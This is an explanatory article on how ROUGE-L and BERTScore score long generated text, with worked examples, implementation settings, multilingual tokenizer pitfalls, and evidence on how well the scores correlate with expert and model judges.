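# ROUGE-L and BERTScore for long generated text, and why they disagree with expert and model judges

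## What does it mean to score a generated document against a reference?

ROUGE-L and BERTScore automatically score a generated text, called the *candidate*, by comparing it with a *reference*, which is another text written for the same task, usually by a person. Each produces a single number, normally between 0 and 1 and often multiplied by 100, that rises as the two texts become more alike. ROUGE-L, introduced in 2004, counts words that appear in both texts in the same order. BERTScore, introduced in 2020, compares the vectors that a pretrained language model assigns to the words, so a synonym can earn credit.

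Researchers built and tested both scores mainly on sentences and short summaries. People now also use them to evaluate answers, reports and articles of hundreds or thousands of words, where the scores often disagree with expert and model judges of the same text. An *expert judge* is a person with knowledge of the subject who rates or ranks candidates. A *model judge* is a large language model prompted to do the same.

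Many studies use crowdworkers instead of experts, and the two groups look for different things. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers and explain each choice. They then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written about different questions for an earlier project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which a person can assess without knowing the subject.

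### Why people use automatic scores

Human judges are slow and expensive. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wrote in *BLEU* (2002) that human evaluations of machine translation could take months and used labour that could not be reused. They proposed an "automated understudy", a score that counts short word sequences common to a translation and its references. ROUGE applies the same idea to summaries, and the U in its name stands for "understudy". Lin estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation for the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly comparison of summarization systems, would take more than 3,000 hours. Long answers also take a long time to judge. The experts whom Xu and colleagues hired needed 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their 260 judgements took about 65 to 130 hours and cost $845.

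An automatic score costs almost nothing per text, and the same texts and settings always give the same number. Those advantages have kept the scores in use despite long-standing criticism. *References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of summarization papers from recent language-processing conferences and BERTScore in 44%. Model judges cost less than human judges. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a 2025 survey by Oliva, Correia and colleagues, reports that they often track human judgement better than the older scores do, but are much slower and more expensive to run than those scores, and that their verdicts change with the wording of the prompt.

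### Similarity and quality

Suppose a reference contains the sentence "The drug lowers blood pressure in most adults." One candidate says "The drug raises blood pressure in most adults", which repeats seven of the eight words but reverses the claim. Another says "Most patients who take the medicine see their hypertension ease", which shares only two words with the reference but means nearly the same thing. Counting shared words gives the first candidate a much higher score. A metric that compares meaning should favor the second, but it may not. Oliva and colleagues note that vector-based scores can treat sentences with opposite meanings as similar.

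Now suppose the reference is out of date and later trials found no effect. A third candidate that reports those trials differs from the reference in both wording and meaning, but it is the best of the three. Similarity to the reference's wording, similarity to its meaning, and quality are separate properties, and people who report a score usually care about quality.

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) compares overlap scores to surrogate endpoints in medicine. A trial of an AIDS drug may measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of how long and how well patients live. This substitute is useful only if studies have shown that it predicts the outcome that matters, and the same is true of a text score.

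When Lin tested ROUGE, the judges read each candidate beside one human-written summary and estimated how much of that summary's content the candidate covered. ROUGE's agreement with these judges is therefore evidence that it measures shared content. It is weaker evidence that ROUGE measures quality, because a candidate with better content than the human summary might get no credit for it.

Good texts on the same subject also differ a great deal from one another. *References Matter* used three collections in which several people had summarized the same documents, and scored each human summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L was 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100. Any of these summaries could serve as a reference, so a ROUGE-L of 28 can come from a poor candidate or from a good one that made different choices. The paper also ranked summarization systems repeatedly, with a different human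 summary as the single reference each time. The ROUGE rankings agreed with one another only very weakly to moderately. BERTScore gave steadier rankings on one collection of news summaries but not on a second, mixed-genre collection, where the comparison covered only four systems.

Similarity is an even worse guide when the candidate is better than the reference, because a score that rises with closeness to the reference penalizes the improvement. For *References Matter*, three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents without knowing who or what had written them. They picked the summary by the language model Claude as the best of nine 17% of the time, and the average human-written one 9% of the time. In the study by Xu and colleagues, experts preferred answers by GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to popular human answers in 62% of comparisons, although history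 experts preferred the human answer about three times in four.

These problems are more serious for long answers to open questions than for one-line answers, because the writer must choose what to include, in what order and in how much detail. Ten optional points allow 1,024 different selections, and the reference records only one. Xu and colleagues describe a "huge space of valid output answers" for any given question. When asked why people go bald on top of the head first, a human writer in one of their examples offered a single theory involving hormones. A model's answer covered hormones and environmental causes, and the expert preferred it as more complete. If the human answer had been the reference, the environmental part would have matched nothing in it. The expert added that both answers had left out genetics, which comparing them with each other could not have revealed.

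### How researchers test a score against judges

To test whether an automatic score can replace judges, researchers measure how well it agrees with the judges' marks on the same texts. Four measures of agreement are common, and an invented example with four texts shows how much their results can differ.

| Text | Judges' mark (of 10) | Judges' rank | Automatic score | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
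| A | 9 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0.52 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 0.32 | 3 |

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs in which the score and the judges place the same text higher. Four texts make six pairs. The score agrees with the judges on four of them and disagrees on A against B and C against D, so agreement is 67%. Random guessing would give 50% on average.

*Kendall correlation* turns the same count into a number between −1 and 1. It subtracts the number of pairs in disagreement from the number in agreement and divides by the total, here (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. A common variant adjusts for ties, which occur often when judges use a five-point scale.

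*Spearman correlation* measures how far each text moves between the two rankings. The formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts. Here all four texts move by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

*Pearson correlation* uses the actual values of the judges' marks and the scores to measure how closely the two follow a straight line. For each text, it multiplies the mark's difference from the average mark by the score's difference from the average score. It then adds up the products and scales the sum to lie between −1 and 1. For these four texts, the correlation is 0.97.

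The same data give a correlation of 0.33, 0.6 or 0.97, depending on the measure. Pearson is high because the score separates the two good texts from the two poor ones by a wide margin. The rank measures are lower because the score reverses the order within each pair. Reiter, who borrowed his thresholds from a German institute that assesses medical treatments, treats a correlation of 0.85 or more as high and anything under 0.70 as low, so the choice of measure alone could move this score from high to low. Four texts are also too few to support a conclusion. Of the 24 possible orderings, five reach a Spearman correlation of 0.6 or better, so a random ranking would do as well about one time in five.

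### Whole systems and individual documents

The other choice is what to correlate. *System-level correlation* compares each system's average mark with its average score over all its texts. *Document-level correlation* compares the marks and scores of individual texts. In the invented example below, three systems each wrote a report on the same three topics. Each cell gives the judges' mark out of 10, then the automatic score out of 100.

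| System | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 / 32 | 7 / 36 | 5 / 40 | 7 / 36 |
| Y | 4 / 37 | 8 / 29 | 6 / 33 | 6 / 33 |
| Z | 5 / 30 | 3 / 34 | 7 / 26 | 5 / 30 |

The systems' average scores line up exactly with their average marks, so the system-level correlation is 1. Choosing a system by its average score therefore gives the right answer, but choosing the highest-scoring report on a topic gives the wrong one every time. The scores correctly order only two of the nine pairs of reports on the same topic. Within each system, the higher a report's score, the lower its mark.

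Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 32 automatic evaluators with human marks on 30 datasets covering summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data. The average system-level correlation was 0.53 for ROUGE-L and 0.60 for BERTScore. Across the texts of a single system, the averages were effectively zero, at −0.03 and −0.02. A GPT-4 judge's correlation also dropped, from about 0.92 to between 0.31 and 0.39 depending on its settings.

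Document-level results depend on how researchers group the texts. Gao and colleagues got the near-zero figures by comparing one system's texts on different inputs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) instead compares different systems' summaries of the same document, then averages over documents. A "summary-level" or "segment-level" figure may come from either method, so it is hard to interpret unless the paper states which one it used.

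Machine translation has the longest record of checking metrics against human judgments. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes that, for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments has exceeded 0.9 when comparing systems but stayed below 0.5 when comparing individual segments. Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Only the system-level correlations for translation were mostly medium or high, and even these varied widely. At a yearly translation contest, the correlation for English to German ranged from −0.43 in one year to 0.83 in another.

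Averaging scores over many texts helps because it cancels errors that differ from text to text. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) describes human marks as unbiased but noisy and automatic scores as biased but steady. It found that in translation, a score could pick the better of two systems more reliably than people when there were few human judgements or when the systems were close in quality. Averaging cannot remove a bias that affects every text, however. For summaries, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) tested only pairs of systems with the small score differences that researchers usually report, and its best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was close to 0. A high system-level correlation can come largely from telling strong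 systems from weak ones, a comparison that is seldom in doubt.

### How far judges agree with one another

No score can be expected to match judges perfectly when the judges disagree with each other. Xu and colleagues measured agreement among their experts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, and two experts chose the same answer about 80% of the time. The researchers attributed the disagreement to experts weighing completeness, accuracy and clarity differently when forming an overall preference, rather than to carelessness.

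Annotators can disagree about the quality of an answer even when they have detailed instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of trained annotators marked answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer. They gave the same mark 52.2% of the time, and agreed more on which answers were poor than on which were good. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), agreement between medical annotators was low in half of the batches, mostly because one saw a tie where the other saw a winner. Agreement was higher in *LFQA-E* (2024), with a kappa of about 0.65. Its annotators first had to reach 90% consistency on a trial set. They judged each answer by how much of the reference's key information it contained, which is a narrower task and closer to measuring similarity in meaning.

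*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) gives a way to calculate the resulting ceiling, which is the highest Pearson correlation that a perfect predictor could be expected to reach. The variance of average marks across texts combines real differences between the texts with noise left over from judges' disagreements. The ceiling is the square root of the real differences' share of that variance. Suppose the average marks have a variance of 1.0, and individual marks for the same text have a variance of 1.5. With three judges per text, the noise in each average is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for real differences and gives a ceiling of √0.5, or 0.71. Six judges would halve the noise and raise the ceiling to 0.82. The method assumes that judges err independently, and Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three or more ratings each.

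The square of the ceiling estimates how well two separate panels would agree, which explains why a score may agree with the average of several judges better than one judge agrees with another. The average contains less noise than either judge alone. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives this for essay marking, where researchers have often treated agreement between two markers as the limit. That agreement is generally below the true limit, and the gap widens as the markers become noisier.

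Noise in the judges' ratings can therefore make a good automatic score look weak. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), automatic scores correlated better with human judgments on items where the annotators agreed more. But noise rarely explains all of a low correlation. Cumlin tested a program that predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech. On one difficult kind of distortion, its correlation with listeners was 0.39 and the ceiling set by the listeners' disagreement was 0.70, so that disagreement explained part of the shortfall and the program's errors explained much of the rest.

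## How does ROUGE-L turn two texts into one number?

ROUGE-L uses the lengths of the reference, the candidate, and their *longest common subsequence* (LCS). A subsequence is what remains of a text after deleting any number of words and leaving the rest in order. "Police the gunman" is a subsequence of "police killed the gunman", but "gunman the police" is not. The LCS is the longest subsequence that both texts contain, and its words need not be adjacent in either text.

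A 20-word sentence has more than a million subsequences, so a program fills in a table instead of comparing them one by one. The table has one row for each reference word and one column for each candidate word. Each cell holds the LCS length for the two texts up to those two words. If the words are the same, the program takes the number diagonally up and to the left and adds 1. If they differ, it copies the larger of the numbers above and to the left. Anything outside the table counts as 0.

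The table below compares the reference "police killed the gunman" with the candidate "police kill the gunman", two sentences that Lin used to explain the score.

| | police | kill | the | gunman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **police** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **killed** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **gunman** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

"Killed" and "kill" are different strings, so the second row adds nothing. The bottom right cell holds the answer, 3, which is the length of the subsequence "police the gunman". Comparing two 3,000-word reports takes a table of nine million cells, which an ordinary computer can fill in seconds.

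### Recall, precision and the F-score

Let m be the number of words in the reference and n the number in the candidate. *Recall* is LCS/m, the share of the reference that the candidate reproduces in order. *Precision* is LCS/n, the share of the candidate that matches. The F-score combines them:

F = (1 + β²) × recall × precision / (recall + β² × precision)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1 they count equally, and the formula simplifies to F = 2·LCS/(m + n). Most software now reports this version.

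"Police kill the gunman" therefore scores 2 × 3/(4 + 4) = 0.75. The candidate "the gunman kill police" uses the same words but reverses who killed whom. Its LCS is "the gunman", so it scores 0.5, and ROUGE-L correctly ranks it lower. Lin also pointed out a weakness in how ROUGE-L scores "the gunman police killed". This candidate keeps two phrases of the reference intact, yet it also scores 0.5, because the LCS can include "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

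ROUGE-L does not penalize gaps between matching words. If the reference is A B C D E F G, the candidates A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D both have a longest common subsequence (LCS) of 4 and the same ROUGE-L, although only the first contains an unbroken run of four words. Lin proposed a variant, ROUGE-W, that favors unbroken runs and gives these two candidates 0.571 and 0.286. In long texts, ignoring gaps also lets common words such as "the" and "of" add up to a long LCS even when the texts are about different subjects.

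The formula also shows how far a false statement can outscore a faithful paraphrase. Take the reference "the drug did not reduce mortality" and two candidates:

| Candidate | LCS | Recall | Precision | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the drug did reduce mortality | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/5 = 1 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| deaths were no lower in the treated group | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/8 = 0.13 | 2/14 = 0.14 |

Leaving out "not" reverses the finding and costs one match out of six. The faithful paraphrase shares only the word "the" with the reference.

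Length also limits the score. A candidate half or twice as long as the reference can score at most 2 × ½/(1 + ½) = 0.67, even if every word of the shorter text appears in order in the longer one. *CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) trained a small language model to write emergency warnings in five languages. Before training, its messages averaged 173 characters against 304 for the references, and its ROUGE-L was 0.211. After training, they averaged 295 characters and the score was 0.331. ROUGE-L alone cannot separate the gain in length from the gain in wording, but BLEU has a term for each. Its wording term rose from 0.114 to 0.177, so the model improved on both.

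Recall alone rewards length. Suppose a 100-word candidate has an LCS of 40 with a 100-word reference, and a 400-word candidate has an LCS of 60. The longer text has higher recall, 0.60 to 0.40, but the shorter one has a higher F score, 0.40 to 0.24. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), whose data Lin used to test ROUGE, set β so high that only recall counted. That was reasonable when every system had to write to the same length, but open-ended answers have no such limit.

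### One LCS for the whole text, or one for each sentence

The calculation above treats each text as a single string of words. For summaries of several sentences, Lin defined another version, usually called *summary-level* ROUGE-L. For each reference sentence, it finds the LCS with every candidate sentence and counts the reference words that appear in at least one of these matches.

In Lin's example, the reference sentence is w1 w2 w3 w4 w5, and the candidate has two sentences, w1 w2 w6 w7 w8 and w1 w3 w8 w9 w5. The reference sentence's LCS is w1 w2 with the first candidate sentence and w1 w3 w5 with the second. Together they cover w1, w2, w3 and w5, so the reference sentence scores 4/5. Recall for the whole text is the sum of matched words over all reference sentences divided by m, and precision is the same sum divided by n. Taken literally, the formula can count the same candidate word once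 for every reference sentence that contains it. This could push precision above 1, so a program has to limit how often each word counts.

The order of the candidate's sentences doesn't affect this version, but it can change the result of a single LCS over the whole text. In Lin's example, the single LCS also matches four words, but only three if the two candidate sentences are swapped.

The gap becomes large with longer passages. Suppose a reference has two equally long sections, A and B, that share no words, and the candidate contains the same sections with B first. A common subsequence cannot include words from both sections, because A comes first in one text and last in the other. The LCS is therefore one section long, half of each text, and whole-text ROUGE-L is 0.5. Summary-level recall is 1, because every reference sentence appears intact in the candidate. With ten such sections in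 reverse order, the whole-text score falls to 0.1 and summary-level recall is still 1.

Neither result is right for every document. A report that covers side effects before benefits may be as good as one that does the opposite, and 0.5 is then far too low. But order is part of the content in instructions or an account of events, and summary-level ROUGE-L would give full marks to a copy of the reference with its sentences shuffled at random.

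Published results often don't make clear which version the researchers used. The usual Python package, Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022), offers both the whole-text score, called rougeL, and the summary-level score, called rougeLsum. According to the package's documentation, *ROUGE score*, rougeLsum treats line breaks as the boundaries between sentences. If a text has no line breaks, rougeLsum treats it as one sentence and gives the same result as rougeL. If the only line breaks are between paragraphs, it compares paragraphs. The split_summaries option makes the package divide the text into sentences itself.

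### Settings that change the score

Researchers can get quite different ROUGE scores for the same output by using different settings. In *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries*, Hong, Conroy and colleagues compared published scores for the best official entry at DUC in 2004. Three papers reported its ROUGE-1 recall, which counts single words in any order, as 39.1%, 38.3% and 30.8%. The choice of settings had moved the score by 8.3 points. When Hong and colleagues scored twelve systems with identical settings, the best and worst were only 4.5 points apart.

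*Stemming* reduces words to a common stem before matching. Google's package offers the Porter stemmer, which removes plural endings and suffixes such as -ing, -ion and -ment. With stemming, "killed" becomes "kill", so "police kill the gunman" scores 1 instead of 0.75. "The gunman kill police" still scores 0.5.

*Stopword removal* deletes very common words such as "the" and "of". English stopword lists usually include "not" too. In the mortality example, removal would reduce both the reference and the false candidate to "drug reduce mortality", so the false candidate would score a perfect 1, while the faithful paraphrase would drop to 0. The original Perl version of ROUGE offered removal with a list of about 600 words. Google left this option out of its package because the list has no clear license and includes words, such as numbers and month names, that matter in some tasks. Users of the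 two programs may therefore be unable to reproduce each other's scores.

When there are several references, Lin's method compares the candidate with each one and keeps the highest score, so adding references can raise a score but not lower it. The original program then repeats the calculation with each reference left out in turn and averages the results. This allows a fair comparison between systems and a human summary, which has one fewer reference to match. TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, another common implementation, also keeps the highest score by default and leaves stemming off.

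### Languages other than English

A program called a tokenizer turns text into the list of words that ROUGE-L needs. The default tokenizer in Google's package lowercases text and keeps only Latin letters and digits. Gonella and colleagues found that it kept only about 2% of the tokens in their Bulgarian references and 5% in their Greek ones, mostly digits and names in Latin script. A score on those tokens would measure little besides agreement on numbers, so they replaced the tokenizer with one that handles all scripts.

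In the Hugging Face forum thread *ROUGE score problem*, a user scored a candidate text against a reference, a five-word Arabic greeting. The candidate was the same greeting without the word for "my friend". The LCS is four words, so ROUGE-L should be 8/9, or 0.89, but the program returned 0.0. Another user traced the fault to a pattern in the tokenizer that keeps only the characters a to z and 0 to 9. The same pattern breaks up words with accented letters, so German "für" becomes "f" and "r".

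*Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns that Hugging Face's version of ROUGE can give zero or near-zero scores for non-Latin scripts unless the user supplies a tokenizer. The problem is easy to miss when some tokens survive, because a text scored against itself still gets 1 even if only a few digits are left. Printing the tokens and reading them is a safer check.

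Writers of Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese do not put spaces between words, so someone has to decide where each token ends. For example, the Chinese reference 药物降低血压 ("the drug lowers blood pressure") and the candidate 药品降低血糖 ("the medicine lowers blood sugar") each have three words of two characters.

| How the program splits the text | LCS | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Only at spaces, so each sentence is one token | 0 | 0 |
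| Into words | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Into single characters | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |

All three results come from the same formula, so interpreting a ROUGE-L score for Chinese requires knowing how the program split the text. *Multilingual ROUGE Scoring*, an adaptation of Google's package, includes word splitters for these four languages and stemmers for 18 others. It removes only punctuation, so it keeps text in other scripts even without a splitter.

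Once a tokenizer keeps the right characters, smaller differences between tokenizers may not matter much. *Can Classical Semantic-Extractive Summarization Be Evaluated in Hindi* (2026) compared two independent ROUGE programs, one that left the Hindi full stop attached to the last word of a sentence and one that removed it. Their scores differed by 0.167 on a test case built to expose the difference, but on real summaries made of sentences copied from the source, it never changed whether a content word matched.

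Better tokens bring ROUGE-L closer to human judgement in some languages but not in others. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, asked readers of eight languages to rate model-written news summaries from 1 to 4. They had deliberately damaged a third of the summaries to get a wider range of quality. They computed ROUGE-L with the standard tokenizer, with the tokenizer from a multilingual version of BERT, which splits words into smaller pieces, and with a tokenizer made for each language. The table shows the Pearson correlation between ROUGE-L scores and the readers' ratings of coherence.

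| Languages | Standard | Multilingual word pieces | Language-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Yoruba | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Japanese, Turkish | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Spanish, Ukrainian | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Arabic, Hebrew | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

In Arabic and Hebrew, the standard score tended to be higher for summaries that readers found less coherent. These languages pack several units of meaning into one written word. Hebrew, for example, writes "and the house" as a single word, which does not match "the house". Splitting words into pieces removed the negative correlation, but it made the result slightly worse in the Chinese and Yoruba group. Mondshine and colleagues suspect that tokenizers divide some long words in the wrong places, which could explain the drop for Japanese and Turkish. No correlation in the table is above 0.23, so even with a suitable tokenizer, ROUGE-L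 is not a good measure of coherence.

### How Lin tested the score in 2004

Lin checked ROUGE against the judges' marks for content coverage from DUC 2001 to 2003. All the correlations are system-level, and those for ROUGE-L varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Year | Systems | Summaries judged per system | Correlation, one reference | Correlation, several references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
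| 100 words, one source document | 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 100 words, one source document | 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 words, several source documents | 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 100 words, several source documents | 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 100 words, several source documents | 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 400 words, several source documents | 2001 | 14 | 29 | not reported | 0.82 |

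ROUGE-L worked very well on summaries of single articles. For 100-word summaries of several articles, Lin concluded that it "did not work well", and suggested that about 30 judged summaries per system were too few for stable human averages. At 200 words, its correlation with human scores was 0.81 across 14 systems and 0.88 across 10. The longest summaries tested were 400 words.

Each correlation is calculated from only 10 to 18 data points, one per system. With 14 systems, a correlation below 0.53 is not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 95% level, and with 10 systems the threshold is 0.63. The one-reference, multi-document results, 0.49 for 2001 and 0.62 for 2002, are both below their thresholds. The 0.82 at 400 words is above the threshold, but its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.51 to 0.94 by a standard approximation.

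In Lin's results, removing stopwords raised the correlation of ROUGE-1 from 0.48 to 0.86 on the 2001 multi-document task, but the figures for ROUGE-L are identical to two decimals with and without stopwords, and with and without stemming, on every task. The most likely explanation is that these options had no effect on ROUGE-L in the version of the program Lin used.

A later analysis, *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths* (Shapira, Gabay and colleagues, 2018), fits that explanation. It computed ROUGE-L recall without stopwords on the 2001 and 2002 multi-document data. For the 14 systems of 2001, with three references, the correlation averaged 0.87 over summaries of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, compared with an average of 0.69 for Lin's figures at the same lengths. For the 10 systems of 2002, with two references, it averaged 0.82. ROUGE-L may therefore have measured content coverage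 better than the 2004 paper suggested, at least for ranking whole systems by recall.

Most people now run a different calculation on long documents. They use an F-score from rougeL, which takes a single LCS over the whole text and penalizes extra length. DUC counted only recall, and Lin's definition for texts of several sentences was the summary-level one. Good results at one length also may not carry over to another, because the systems' rankings change with length. In the 2001 data, Shapira and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.61 between the judges' rankings at 50 words and at 400. The system that the judges ranked first at 50 words came sixth at 200 and at 400.

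## How does BERTScore compare two texts, and what was it tested on?

ROUGE-L gives a word credit only if the other text contains the same string. BERTScore instead measures how similar the words are. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019 preprint, 2020 conference paper) illustrates the need for this with the reference "people like foreign cars". The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" means the same thing but shares only "cars" with the reference, so its ROUGE-L is 0.25. "People like visiting places abroad" has a different meaning but shares two words with the reference, so it scores 0.44.

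### From tokens to a score

BERTScore first splits each text into tokens with the encoder's own tokenizer, which keeps common words whole and breaks rarer ones into pieces. The encoder then processes the reference and the candidate separately, each up to a limit of 512 tokens for most of the usual models. It gives every token a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. These numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different vectors in sentences about rivers and loans. The encoder produces new vectors at each of its layers, and BERTScore uses those from a single layer, which the user or the software fixes in advance.

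Next, the program scales every vector to length 1 and computes the cosine of the angle between each reference vector and each candidate vector. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each reference token keeps its highest cosine with any candidate token, and recall is the average of these maxima. Precision is the same average taken over the candidate's tokens. For m reference tokens r and n candidate tokens c:

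recall = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

precision = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table below gives invented cosines for a reference of three tokens and a candidate of two.

| | Candidate token 1 | Candidate token 2 | Highest in row |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference token 1** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Reference token 2** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Reference token 3** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
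| **Highest in column** | 0.9 | 0.8 | |

Recall is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.767, precision is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, and F is 0.806. Exchanging the two texts would swap precision and recall but leave F unchanged.

If the cosine were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, BERTScore recall would be the share of reference words that occur anywhere in the candidate. In this respect BERTScore is closer to ROUGE-1, which also ignores word order, than to ROUGE-L.

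BERTScore is slower than counting matching words because it runs an encoder, but the difference is small for short texts. Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translated sentences in 15.6 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 5.4 seconds for a standard BLEU program.

### Weighting rare tokens

In the formulas above every token counts equally, including commas and "the". An optional weighting by *inverse document frequency* (idf) gives more influence to tokens that few references contain. The weight of a token w is

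idf(w) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain w)

The program multiplies each token's highest cosine by the token's weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight. Suppose a test has 1,000 reference sentences. Ten of them contain the first reference token in the table, 100 contain the second, and all of them contain the third. With natural logarithms the weights are 4.6, 2.3 and 0, and recall becomes (4.6 × 0.9 + 2.3 × 0.8)/6.9 = 0.867. It rises from 0.767 because the worst-matched token no longer counts. (The actual program adds 1 to the counts so that it can handle tokens that no reference contains.)

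The weights come from the references in the test, so all systems in one comparison get the same weights, but a candidate's score can change when the same text appears in a different test. A few long documents are a poor basis for these weights. If all five reference reports in a test are about diabetes, "diabetes" gets a weight of zero. Zhang and colleagues also ignored how often a token occurs within a text, because a word seldom occurs twice in one sentence. That reasoning doesn't apply to a report, where words often repeat.

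In the researchers' experiments, idf weighting sometimes helped a little and sometimes not at all, and they left it out of most of them. The English example on the page for their software, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, also runs without it.

### Rescaling against a baseline

Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but actual BERTScores fall in a much narrower band, since even unrelated sentences get fairly high values. Baseline rescaling stretches that band. For each language and encoder, Zhang and colleagues paired a million sentences at random with other sentences from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The average score of these unrelated pairs is the baseline b:

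rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

With an illustrative baseline of 0.70, the F of 0.806 becomes (0.806 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.35. On this scale the candidate is about a third of the way from an unrelated sentence to an identical one. A raw score below the baseline becomes negative. The method rescales F directly; rescaling precision and recall first and then combining them would give 0.31 here.

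The baseline is the same for every text in a comparison, so rescaling changes the scores but not their ranking or their correlation with other measures. Zhang and colleagues scored one translation system's German output with a multilingual encoder and another system's English output with an English encoder. The raw F scores were 0.867 and 0.943, but after rescaling they were almost level, at 0.656 and 0.664. These figures imply baselines of about 0.62 and 0.83, so a raw score of 0.85 would rescale to about 0.6 with the multilingual encoder and about 0.1 with the English one.

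The BERTScore software has offered rescaling as an option since version 0.3.0. It also prints a code beside each result, such as "roberta-large_L17_no-idf_version=0.3.0", which records the encoder, the layer, whether idf weighting was used, and the software version. A published BERTScore is hard to interpret without this information.

### What greedy matching ignores

BERTScore matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, regardless of how the other tokens are matched. This is called *greedy matching*. In the table, the second and third reference tokens both match the second candidate token. If the third reference token is a qualification that the candidate left out, it still contributes a similarity of 0.6 to the recall average. Strict one-to-one matching would leave it unmatched and lower recall from 0.767 to 0.567.

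Greedy matching also does little to penalize repetition. If a candidate is the whole reference written out twice, ROUGE-L drops to 0.67 because of the extra length. In BERTScore, both copies of a token can match the same reference token, so precision should stay close to 1.

Zhang and colleagues compared greedy matching with MoverScore, which distributes the matches so that no token takes too many. They used seven sets of translations into English, with human scores for individual sentences. Without MoverScore's other refinements, greedy matching correlated better with the human scores on six of the seven sets. When both methods used all of those refinements, it did better on four. The simpler method therefore seems to lose little accuracy on sentences, though sentences contain few tokens that could compete for the same match.

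BERTScore has no step that checks who did what to whom. If each word had one fixed vector, "police killed the gunman" and "the gunman killed police" would get a perfect score because they contain the same words. BERTScore can distinguish them only to the extent that the encoder gives "police" different vectors as killer and as victim.

### The original tests

The main test used data from the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where people had scored translations by 149 systems in 14 language pairs, seven into English and seven out of it. For individual sentences, the Kendall correlation between BERTScore's F and the human scores ranged from 0.264 for Chinese-to-English to 0.728 for English-to-German. If there are no ties, BERTScore ordered 63% and 86% of pairs of translations the same way as the human scores. Sentence-level BLEU had a lower correlation in all 14 language pairs,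 by 0.05 to 0.19.

For whole systems, BERTScore had less room to improve on BLEU because the Pearson correlations of both scores were above 0.94 on 12 of the 14 language pairs. The worst result was for Turkish to English, where only five systems took part. Zhang and colleagues also built 10,000 artificial systems for each language pair by randomly picking one real system's translation for each sentence. The table shows the Turkish-to-English correlations for the real and artificial systems.

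| | BLEU | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall | BERTScore F | F with idf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 real systems | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 artificial systems | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Idf weighting made F much better on the real systems and much worse on the artificial ones. With five data points, a correlation below 0.88 is not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 95% level, so the first row doesn't show which version is best. The paper reports only absolute values, so we can't tell whether a correlation was positive or negative.

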